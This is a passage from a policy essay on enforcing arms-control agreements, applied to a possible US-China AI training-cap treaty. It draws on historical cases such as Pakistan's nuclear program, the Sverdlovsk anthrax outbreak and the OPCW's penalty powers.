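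That is discouraging for a treaty between only the United States and China, because each country's only partner would be its rival, and countries outside the treaty might hardly react to a violation. A violator of a wider treaty would have more partners to lose, and the others could continue without it. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that a withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty so that cooperation continues. This could not happen in a two-party treaty, because only one member would remain.

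Reputation also helps most when the temptation to cheat is small. If concern for reputation lowers the payoff from cheating (T) by 1, the weight needed on future payoffs falls from 0.50 to 0.33 when T was originally 5, but stays at about 0.89 when T was originally 20.

### Which AI agreements need enforcement

No AI treaty has tested either school of thought, but states' incentives to comply differ between a channel for communicating about incidents, a duty to declare training runs and a cap on training.

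An agreement to warn of AI incidents, like the channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, is shallow. It leaves both countries free to develop what they like, and neither gains much by hiding a minor incident. Failures would more likely come from the reporting problems that Triolo raised. Clear definitions and regular contact would reduce those problems more than sanctions would, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. The exception is a serious accident in a secret military program, which a country would have reason to hide because a warning would reveal the program.

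Each of the two schools is partly right about a duty to declare large training runs. Chayes and Chayes note that governments often excuse a missing report as a technical lapse, but the members of the Montreal Protocol pressed hard for reports because the treaty could not work without them. Governments would have the same reason to press for declarations here, since declarations are all they would be exchanging. Some breaches would still be honest mistakes, for example over how to count a run split between two companies, and officials could settle those by consultation. But a government that deliberately hid a run could gain a period of secret progress, and the other side would need some way to outweigh that gain. Large runs recur, which works in the treaty's favor because each government would regularly have new declarations from the other side to lose. Daley calls an agreement to warn a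 weaker bargain than a cap, and that weakness may make it easier to keep.

How much enforcement a training cap needs depends on where the parties set it. A cap above anything either country plans to train would be as shallow as the 1972 missile freeze, and both might keep it for years without any threat of punishment. Stopping the next generation of models would take a deep cap, which would require each government to give up systems that it wants and could build. The reward for cheating would then be largest when the other side was holding back. The enforcement school has the better argument about a deep cap, and if either government thinks a lead might be decisive, the threat to end the treaty will not be enough to prevent cheating.

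A fixed cap may also require more restraint over time. As data centers grow, the gap widens between what a country is allowed to train and what it could train, although better algorithms would let it do more within the limit. Enforcement that was adequate when the parties signed could be too weak a few years later.

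## Why governments play down evidence against a treaty partner

A government has to say that its treaty partner has cheated before it can end the treaty over the violation, impose sanctions or even demand an explanation. But governments often know more than they are willing to say, sometimes for years.

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator and critic of arms control, listed several reasons for this silence in a 1983 article on Soviet violations. The national security adviser recommended the article to President Reagan, and a copy is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop wanted to discredit the talks with Moscow, so his account of officials' motives is partisan. But some of the same motives appear in the Reagan administration's files.

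### What an accusation costs the accuser

Politicians can also have personal reasons to play down violations. Wallop argued that many had staked their reputations on arms control and feared that voters would blame them if a treaty failed. He cited Iklé's example of Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles.

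A leader who announces a violation also has to propose a new policy to make up for it, which will probably be more expensive and more frightening than carrying on with the treaty. It is easier to call the violation insignificant. Wallop added that it is never "a good time" to make an accusation, because there is usually a negotiation under way that it might upset. Allies make this worse, because each can use the others' reluctance to justify its own.

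Other governments would like to reveal intelligence about violations but fear exposing the sources and methods behind it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often face this problem. A published photograph shows a rival how much a satellite can see, and a quoted conversation may identify the informant.

Finally, the accuser may need the violator's help with something it considers more important. The best-documented example is American policy toward Pakistan in the 1980s.

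### Pakistan's bomb and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its nuclear weapons program broke promises to the United States rather than treaty obligations. At the time, the United States was using Pakistan to supply the Afghans fighting the Soviet army.

In July 1982, Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq. Walters told him that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" that Pakistani agents were trying to have parts for nuclear weapons made abroad. Zia conceded that the information "must be true" and then denied everything, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. By December, Secretary of State George Shultz was warning Reagan of "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking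 his assurances.

Congress then tried to make American aid conditional. In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The White House and its supporters won a weaker test, the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Pakistan could therefore work on a weapon without losing its aid, as long as it did not have a finished device.

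Kenneth Adelman, who then headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in June 1986 that Zia had "lied to us again" about keeping uranium enrichment below 5 percent. On October 27 Reagan signed the certification anyway. *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Reagan 1986) is a single sentence followed by an instruction to publish it, and it offers no evidence.

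The following July, US customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the argument that followed. Adelman wanted to cut off aid, but the State Department feared this would weaken Reagan in his talks with Moscow about Afghanistan. In August a senior American diplomat, Michael Armacost, told Zia that Washington had information that Pakistan was enriching uranium to above 90 percent, far beyond the agreed limit. Zia answered that the Americans would have to accept his word.

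On December 17, 1987, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan again certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan*, administration sources had said the purpose was to open the way for a six-year, $4 billion aid program. Another law, the Solarz amendment, ended aid to countries that tried to smuggle nuclear goods out of the United States. In January 1988 Reagan applied it to Pakistan and immediately waived the penalty, so even an official finding brought no response. One congressman had predicted this, arguing that a law that put a president in such a difficult position made a waiver almost inevitable.

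The certifications may have been true as worded, since developing a bomb is not the same as possessing one. Reagan also argued that aid was the best way to dissuade Pakistan from building a bomb, because it would give Washington influence. But Pakistan kept enriching uranium while it received the aid. In 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying. The United States then could not deliver 28 F-16 aircraft that Pakistan had ordered (Senator Larry Pressler, Congressional Record, 1995). Pakistan's program had advanced by then, which may partly explain the change, but the timing suggests the war was the main reason for the earlier leniency.

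### When publicity might encourage others to cheat

A government may also keep quiet to protect the rules themselves. Carnegie and Carson have also studied this motive, using a model with a violating state, an enforcer and an onlooker. The enforcer sees a violation that the onlooker can't see, and decides whether to reveal it. If it does, the onlooker might break the rules too, either because it now feels threatened or because it concludes that fewer states obey them than it had thought.

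In a simplified version, the enforcer gains 1 for each of the other two states that obeys the rules and loses a small amount s if it hides a violation. Its choice depends on how both states would react. In each cell below, the first figure is the enforcer's payoff from publicizing the violation and the second is its payoff from hiding it.

| | Onlooker would obey anyway | Onlooker would cheat if it knew |
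|---|---|---|
| Violator would give in to pressure | Reveal (2 against 1 − s) | Reveal (2 against 1 − s) |
| Violator would not give in | Reveal (1 against 1 − s) | Hide (0 against 1 − s) |

So the enforcer hides a violation only when it can't reverse it and expects others to follow. (The model also assumes that the onlooker won't cheat on mere suspicion.)

The two researchers compared these predictions with American decisions about states that had secretly pursued nuclear weapons since the late 1960s. They used declassified documents to judge whether officials expected each state to give in, and whether they expected other states to seek weapons in response. The United States concealed what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, where officials thought the programs were hard to reverse and likely to be copied. It revealed what it knew in the other eight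 cases. In the 1970s, for example, the United States had great leverage over South Korea, and it leaked information to the press and pressed the South Korean government until the country suspended its program. The United States did not expect to stop Brazil's program, but publicized it because officials saw little risk that other states would copy it.

The clearest example of silence is the United States' handling of Israel's nuclear program. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", because Arab states might seek their own bombs or Soviet protection.

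The model fits the history well, but there are only 13 cases, and officials may have written about the danger of publicity because they had other reasons to keep quiet. The Pakistan case fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Concealment can also lead to more violations, because states that know the enforcer sometimes hides them are no longer reassured by its silence and may start cheating as a precaution.

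### Evidence that officials can read either way

In the Pakistani case, senior officials had little doubt about what was happening. When the evidence is weaker, a government can avoid an unwelcome conclusion without hiding anything.

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite used to detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air gives off two peaks of light because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, both parties to the 1963 treaty that banned such tests.

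A panel of outside scientists appointed by President Carter's administration concluded in 1980 that the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in an unusual way, and a small meteoroid hitting the satellite might have caused the flash. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory thought that underwater sound recordings pointed to a test, and several intelligence analysts agreed. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a weapon.

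Confirming a test would have been awkward for Carter. He had brokered Israel's peace treaty with Egypt six months before the flash, and he was asking the Senate to approve a strategic arms treaty whose critics doubted that Washington could detect cheating. This does not prove that politics shaped the panel's finding, and experts still disagree about the flash. But because the evidence was ambiguous, each agency could defend its reading, and the government never had to name a culprit.

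Disagreements about evidence easily lead people to suspect bad motives. Wallop described a dispute over whether Soviet underground tests had exceeded a limit of 150 kilotons. In 1977 American geophysicists persuaded the government to change the formula it used to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic waves, and most of the apparent violations disappeared. Wallop believed the geophysicists had done this to protect arms control. Their defenders said the old formula was wrong, and a joint experiment at the Soviet test site in 1988 supported them.

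### Complaining in private

Governments can also acknowledge a violation to the other party without telling the public. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where their officials met privately to discuss complaints about the first strategic arms agreements. Roberts quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who in 1985 called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

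Complaining privately had advantages, though. In the 1970s the United States complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defense radar against ballistic missiles, which the 1972 treaty on missile defenses prohibited, and the activity soon stopped. Because the complaint was private, Moscow could back down without admitting a violation. Private complaints suit misunderstandings and minor breaches, and they avoid the danger that publicity will encourage other states to cheat. They work less well against a government that gains a lot by cheating, because they bring no pressure from allies or voters, and the violator can draw out the talks for as long as it needs.

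### The cost of a false alarm

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described a "yellow rain" that made people ill, and the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made from fungi. Most other laboratories did not find the toxins in their samples. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that the yellow spots were largely pollen from the droppings of wild bees, but the US government never withdrew the charge.

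According to Roberts, the episode led many allies to conclude that they could not trust the United States "to keep the evidence straight". He thinks it contributed to the skepticism Washington met in the 1990s, when it accused Iran of seeking forbidden weapons and bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons. The weak accusation gave an excuse to allies who wanted to avoid imposing penalties. It also hurt the credibility of better-founded charges, such as those about the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

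Caution can therefore be sensible, particularly when better evidence may arrive soon and waiting would do little harm. How a government handles its doubts can help show whether it is being cautious or evasive. A cautious government tries to resolve them, for instance by asking for an inspection. In the Pakistani case, the White House instead supported a test that excluded most of the troubling evidence.

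### Evidence of a hidden training run

All of these motives could affect an American government that learned of a secret Chinese training run, or a Chinese government that learned of an American one. In the invented case of the cold store, Washington would lose its source if it published what the technician said. If analysts had instead recognized the run from its pattern of power use, publishing that evidence would show Beijing how to disguise the next one.

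The evidence would probably be ambiguous as well. Analysts would have to estimate the size of the run from the number of chips, their efficiency and how long they ran, much as geophysicists estimated the size of explosions from seismic waves. If analysts put the hypothetical run at three times the limit but could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, its true size might be as low as the limit itself. The chips might also have been serving an existing model to customers or carrying out many small, legal runs. An agency that wanted to save the treaty could stress these possibilities, even if another that distrusted the treaty pointed to the secrecy of the building.

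Even with firm evidence, a president might hesitate to publicly accuse China during trade talks. A president who had signed the treaty would also have to admit that it had failed. Announcing that China had an illegal and possibly very capable model would bring immediate demands for a response, and a president without one ready might prefer to wait.

Whether publicity would encourage further cheating depends partly on timing. If a training run is still under way, inspectors can stop it, which gives the accuser a reason to speak. Once the run is over, the violator can copy the finished model, and nobody can be sure that it has deleted every copy. In Carnegie and Carson's model, an enforcer hides this kind of hard-to-reverse violation if it expects others to follow. In a treaty with many members, other governments that learned of the violation might well start secret runs of their own. A two-country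 treaty would have no third member to hide the violation from, but each government might still worry that its own AI companies would demand release from the limits.

There are also reasons to expect less silence than in the 1980s. Pakistan's bomb was mainly a danger to India, whereas a secret Chinese model might threaten the United States directly. Politicians who wanted to look tough on China, and companies that disliked the treaty, would have reasons to publicize any evidence they obtained, and perhaps to exaggerate it. The greater danger might then be an accusation based on weak evidence, as in the yellow rain case.

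### Whether a body that must publish would help

One possible remedy is to give the decision to a neutral inspectorate that must publish its findings. A president worried about the wider relationship could then tell Beijing that he did not control the announcement. Fixed standards of proof would make it harder for agencies to choose a convenient reading of the evidence, and other countries might find an inspectorate more credible than either party.

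But the inspectorate can only publish what it knows, and some of the best evidence would come from national intelligence agencies. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing intelligence with inspectors critical to verification, though the agencies may lose their sources and the inspectors may be used in someone else's dispute. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran's nuclear program that officials from a country critical of the program had leaked. People in Vienna, where the International Atomic Energy Agency is based, speculated that the leakers wanted to prevent negotiations with Iran. The agency's director refused to say whether it knew of the document, and the Carnegie Endowment (2012) thought he was right to be careful.

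A duty to publish everything could therefore backfire. Carnegie and Carson argue that international bodies can encourage disclosure if they can act on sensitive information while keeping it secret. According to a summary by PoliSciData, they found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Other changes after the Cold War, including stronger inspections, may explain some of that fall.

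In the earlier illustrative figures, the overall chance of a damaging response was about 17 percent. If a duty to publish raised acknowledgement from 60 to 90 percent, that chance would rise to about 25 percent. But if intelligence agencies then shared so little that detection fell from 80 to 53 percent, the chance would fall back to about 17 percent.

A better rule might require the inspectorate to publish its conclusion, and how confident it is, by a deadline while keeping the sources secret. Other countries would then have to take part of the case on trust, so the inspectorate would need evidence of its own, such as chip logs or site visits, and a record of clearing suspects as well as accusing them. It would also need the power to publish without its board's approval, because on an evenly split board like the one in the cold store example, either government could block a finding.

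## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and the Soviet biological weapons programme

The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate that could publish a finding. The Soviet Union violated it for nearly two decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) describes the Soviet program as far ahead of any other known program. The United States challenged Moscow in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but the program continued for more than another decade.

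### What the Biological Weapons Convention offered

The Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed in 1972 and which took effect in March 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, as CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, points out. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or transfer germs and toxins as weapons, but they may keep small amounts for vaccines and other protective work. Whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty can therefore depend on how much of a germ it holds and why. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

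A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request consultations under Article V. Under Article VI, it can submit a complaint with evidence to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. It can also withdraw from the treaty. The treaty provides no inspectors and lists no penalties, and the Soviet Union could veto any Council action. No member used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violations and its draft resolution won too few votes (Arms Control Law, *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*). If an AI treaty relied on the Council, a permanent member accused of cheating could likewise veto the response.

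### The outbreak and the accusation

In April and May 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, fell ill with anthrax, and dozens died. That October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American records, which show that the CIA at first treated an accident at a weapons institute as one possibility and saw too little evidence to blame the deaths on illegal stocks.

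After more detailed newspaper reports appeared early in 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. The United States had held this evidence for most of a year without seeing what it might mean.

In March 1980 a committee of the intelligence agencies blamed the outbreak on an accident at the military site (State Department, *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, 1980). It reasoned that so many victims implied more anthrax than peaceful work would need, and found a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active weapons program there. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but thought the evidence for current production inadequate. Its position still described a violation, because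 the treaty bans stocks as well as production.

The American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow on March 17 in a démarche, or formal diplomatic protest, four days before the treaty's review conference in Geneva was due to end. In *Congressional Consultations on BW Convention Compliance Question*, Earle (1980) described briefing congressional leaders before Moscow replied. Earle headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as Iklé had before him, and Senator Frank Church put Iklé's question to him, asking what the United States would do next if the answer was negative. Earle said officials were waiting for the reply, drafting a statement for Geneva and giving "general consideration to any further steps". Representative Clement Zablocki wanted the allies to take the lead because Moscow distrusted anything Washington did. Earle asked Congress to show restraint.

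### Moscow's reply and Washington's next steps

The Soviet Union replied on March 20, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) gives the text. Moscow admitted an outbreak of anthrax but attributed it to natural causes, saying that people had eaten meat from infected cattle, which traders had sold in breach of veterinary rules. It said the outbreak had nothing to do with the treaty and that someone was using it to "cast a shadow" on the treaty during the Geneva conference. The Soviet official who delivered the reply also complained that the ambassador's private representations had reached the press within 24 hours.

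*Time* reported that a State Department spokesman at first called the Soviet explanation "plausible", but senior officials then said they were not satisfied with it. By the end of the month the administration had decided to reject it, according to *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980). The administration asked for confidential talks between American and Soviet medical and veterinary specialists, but Moscow refused.

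The United States tried again on October 4. *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* reports that Muskie gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a paper that first reaffirmed the American commitment to ratifying SALT II, the 1979 treaty on strategic nuclear arms. The paper then said that the Sverdlovsk problem "will not simply go away", proposed expert talks again and mentioned "possible multilateral action". It came closest to a threat when it warned that the dispute could affect ratification of SALT II, but losing the treaty would have hurt the United States too, and the paper had already said that Washington wanted it. Dobrynin replied that the two sides had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and that he saw no use in discussing it further.

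By October 1981, under President Reagan, the United States had made six démarches about Sverdlovsk without a satisfactory answer. An interagency paper from that month, the CIA's *CBW SIG Issues* (1981), set out the remaining options and recommended publicity at the United Nations and a meeting of the treaty's members to strengthen its verification. Officials would consider the treaty's two remaining remedies only later: a complaint to the Security Council, which "the Soviets will certainly veto", and withdrawal.

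Neither a complaint to the Security Council nor withdrawal from the convention offered the United States much. Forcing Moscow to veto an inquiry would have made its obstruction public, but it would also have shown every other member that the complaint procedure was useless against a great power. A full complaint would also have required revealing intelligence. Withdrawal would have freed the United States to build weapons it had already decided it did not want, and given Moscow an excuse to leave too.

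### The scientific dispute

The agencies asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later helped discredit the yellow rain charge, to examine their evidence on Sverdlovsk. He doubted the evidence, much of which came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in the city also told Meselson he had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that an accident might have happened during legal defensive research.

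In 1986 Soviet officials invited Meselson to Moscow to hear their account, and two years later Soviet physicians presented it in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson called the account plausible, though in January 1988 he told American diplomats that its truth "was another question", according to a State Department cable. At a Senate hearing in 1989 he said that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. In an unsigned memo, the Meselson Archive's *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee judged the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and advised Washington to stop citing the epidemic as evidence but to keep pressing Moscow about secret military work.

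The Soviet account was false, but the skeptics had some grounds for doubt. The CIA believed that soldiers were handling the outbreak almost alone and treated this as evidence of a military cause, but later research found that civilians ran almost all of the public health work. American estimates of the death toll ran as high as 2,000, while the Soviet figure of 64 was nearly right.

Moscow also controlled the best evidence. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, and Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners. As long as the Soviet Union refused visits, its critics could offer only indirect proof, and the treaty did not penalise the refusal. Baker and colleagues propose that an AI treaty should make non-cooperation a violation. That would close the gap in the treaty's text, but somebody would still have to punish the violation.

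### A defector and quiet pressure on Gorbachev

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of the main institutes of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that the Soviet Union had set up in the 1970s to develop biological weapons. He told the British about a huge program that included genetically engineered germs, and they shared this with Washington. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that President George H. W. Bush did not mention the program when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December.

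Soviet documents that Hoffman obtained show that officials knew in those same weeks what Pasechnik could reveal. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said about never having biological weapons. Ten years of denial had made the truth harder to admit, and the ministry withdrew the idea the next day, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

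On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint démarche. The Politburo member in charge of military industry wrote to Gorbachev about the program the next day, but left out much of the truth. Two days later Secretary of State James Baker handed Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze a paper on the subject in the back of a limousine, with only two interpreters present. Bush raised it privately with Gorbachev at Camp David in June, and Baker supplied another paper in July. Shevardnadze's talking points for August 1 still read, "We have no biological weapons." The pressure led to the first visits by British and American experts in January 1991, but the experts came away more suspicious.

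Britain's role had grown since the first accusation in 1980. That year, Washington did not propose detailed talks with London about Sverdlovsk until August, five months after the démarche, and planned to bring in other allies later, if at all. Zablocki had wanted the allies to take the lead. Ten years later, Britain had the best source and joined the protest as an equal. A file list from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation shows that the prime minister's briefing for her June 1990 meeting with Gorbachev covered biological weapons.

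But Britain was no more willing than the United States to make the matter public. Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in The Spectator (1993), more than three years after he defected. Protecting him was one good reason for silence. The two governments may also have hoped that Gorbachev would find it easier to close the program if he did not have to admit to it, but he did not close it.

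### Yeltsin's admission and the 1994 study

The admission came from a new government, led by Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told Bush that the American accusations were right and that an accident at a weapons site had caused the outbreak. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". When asked why he had kept quiet until then, he said that nobody had asked him. This fits Roberts's observation that few violators return to compliance without a change of regime.

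Yeltsin's statement was only a politician's word, and Russian officials soon disputed it. Meselson finally got permission to take a team to the city in 1992 and 1993, and *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) provided independent evidence. By then, Russian pathologists had reported on 42 autopsies from 1979. Their paper, *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, found damage typical of inhaled anthrax in all of them. This ruled out meat as the main cause, but did not show where the spores had come from.

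The team began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes, hospital lists and interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They dropped three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors.

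They then mapped where 66 of these 77 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty of those locations were in a strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

Five patients who neither lived nor normally worked in that part of the city helped the team date the release. They had attended army reserve classes beside Compound 19, beginning on Monday, April 2. Records from the city's airport showed that between that morning and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2. The team concluded that a cloud of spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day.

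The study also estimated how much had escaped. In a factory workshop 2.8 km downwind, about 2 percent of the workers died. On one set of assumptions, drawn from monkey experiments and an American estimate for humans, a dose of about nine spores would kill 2 percent of those exposed. The team's model of the cloud implies that each worker inhaled a little over two of every billion spores released, so the release was

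9 / (2.25 × 10⁻⁹) = 4 × 10⁹ spores

This many spores weigh a few milligrams. Other monkey data gave an estimate 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. American analysts had put the release at up to 10 kilograms, and one veteran of the old American weapons program said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures.

The disagreement matters because the 1980 assessment had inferred a violation from the large quantity of anthrax, whereas a gram or less could have come from defensive research. Meselson and colleagues said that they had shown where the anthrax came from, but that nobody had yet established what the compound was doing with it. The evidence of a violation came mainly from insiders. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who had also defected, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that workers had forgotten to replace a filter.

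### What the program did after 1980

The Soviet program grew after the American accusations, so exposure alone did not deter cheating. Yeltsin said that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped after the outbreak, but that the work moved elsewhere. Wampler and Blanton describe a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which the Soviet Union built to replace the lost production. The plant worked with a strain of anthrax three times as lethal as the one at Sverdlovsk, and could have made an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by the end the program included five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. The Reagan administration's public charges had understated the program, though many scientists had thought them exaggerated.

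The Soviet Union spent money and time moving production, but no other government forced it to do so. The deaths of dozens of people in a large city may have prompted the move more than anything Washington did. The Soviet Union kept the whole military benefit of its cheating, since new laboratories could use everything its scientists had already learned.

Fear of American cheating also drove the program. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for more than a decade, found that officials expanded anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was secretly doing the same (their history is summarized in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). The treaty gave Moscow no way to check whether the United States was complying. Reciprocal inspections might have reduced that fear, though the Soviet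 Union had rejected on-site inspection in other arms talks. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet government also saw new military possibilities in genetic engineering. Inspections would not have removed that motive.

### Inspections by agreement

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States tried to settle the matter through the trilateral process. The State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) sets out the terms. Russia said that it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programs. It agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up a working group to discuss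 visits.

British and American officials visited four Russian facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994. A minister who gave those dates to the UK Parliament in April 1999 reported no later visits. Western inspectors never gained entry to the military site at Sverdlovsk, according to PBS Frontline. The agreement was weakest for military laboratories, the most suspect sites, because it gave Russia's military a say in whether anyone visited them and set no deadline or penalty for delay. Reciprocity also caused friction. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Washington had kept the treaty and so was in a "very different position" from Moscow after a "20-year Soviet violation".

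Meanwhile, the Russian military went back to denial. In 1998 a general at the defense ministry said that he had analyzed three explanations of the outbreak by computer, and that sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute had scored highest. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still reports considerable uncertainty about how much of the Soviet program Russia dismantled. The United States funded joint projects with former weapons scientists, which is closer to what the managerial school recommends. These projects may have kept the scientists' skills from reaching other countries, but they could not open the military sites.

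### Why the response was so weak

Three American presidents faced the question with different evidence and different aims.

| Period | Evidence | What else Washington wanted | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (Carter) | Circumstantial, with a partial State Department dissent | SALT II | Protests and requests for expert talks |
| 1981–88 (Reagan) | Still circumstantial, and scientists disagreed | Little from Moscow at first, arms agreements later | Repeated public accusations |
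| 1989–91 (Bush) | A senior insider's testimony | A stable Gorbachev and a settlement on Germany | Private protests and negotiated visits |

Uncertain evidence explains some of the American caution in the first decade. If a president had imposed sanctions in 1986, eminent scientists would have said that he was punishing the Soviet Union for an outbreak caused by contaminated meat. But the American response became quieter after Pasechnik removed most of the doubt, which suggests that uncertainty was not the main obstacle to a stronger response.

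The wish to protect other dealings with Moscow explains the response in 1980 and 1990 better than the response in the years between. Reagan had opposed SALT II and was glad to accuse the Soviet Union in public, yet the options his officials drew up in 1981 included almost nothing that would have hurt Moscow much.

The Carter and Reagan administrations had few penalties left. Carter had already restricted grain sales and asked the Senate to delay SALT II, both in response to the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so he could not use them again over Sverdlovsk. Reagan's officials wanted new chemical weapons to match a Soviet arsenal and gain leverage in chemical arms talks, not as a penalty for Sverdlovsk. For most of the 1980s, the lack of a usable penalty seems the best explanation for the weak response, and doubts about the evidence made that lack easier to accept.

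By 1990, a lack of leverage explains the weak Western response less well. The Soviet economy was failing, and Thatcher's June briefing covered Western aid as well as biological weapons, so her government and Bush's had aid they could withhold. Hoffman describes papers, private talks and visits, but no threat to withhold it. The most likely reason is that both leaders thought Gorbachev's survival mattered more than the biological weapons programme, and feared that public punishment would help his opponents. They may have been right, but Soviet officials could reasonably conclude that even a proven violation would have few consequences for them.

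## Chemical weapons: official findings of guilt and the penalties that followed

The biological weapons treaty left each government to judge for itself whether Moscow was cheating. The chemical weapons treaty has an inspectorate, which since 2018 has had the power to name the government behind an attack. It named Syria, but the official penalties came years after the attacks and did Syria little harm. The missile strikes that did hurt Syria came within days of the chemical attacks that prompted them, before any international body had named who was responsible.

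### What the OPCW can do to a violator

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Its 193 members make up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how the treaty divides enforcement among three OPCW bodies. A Technical Secretariat inspects and investigates. An Executive Council of 41 states considers the Secretariat's reports and can tell a member to correct a problem by a deadline. Only the Conference, where every member has a vote, can impose a penalty.

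Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out three responses by the Conference. If a member misses the Council's deadline, the Conference may suspend its rights under the treaty until it complies. If a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may "recommend collective measures", such as limits on trade, which members are free to ignore. In cases of particular gravity, it must refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every state, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France can veto them.

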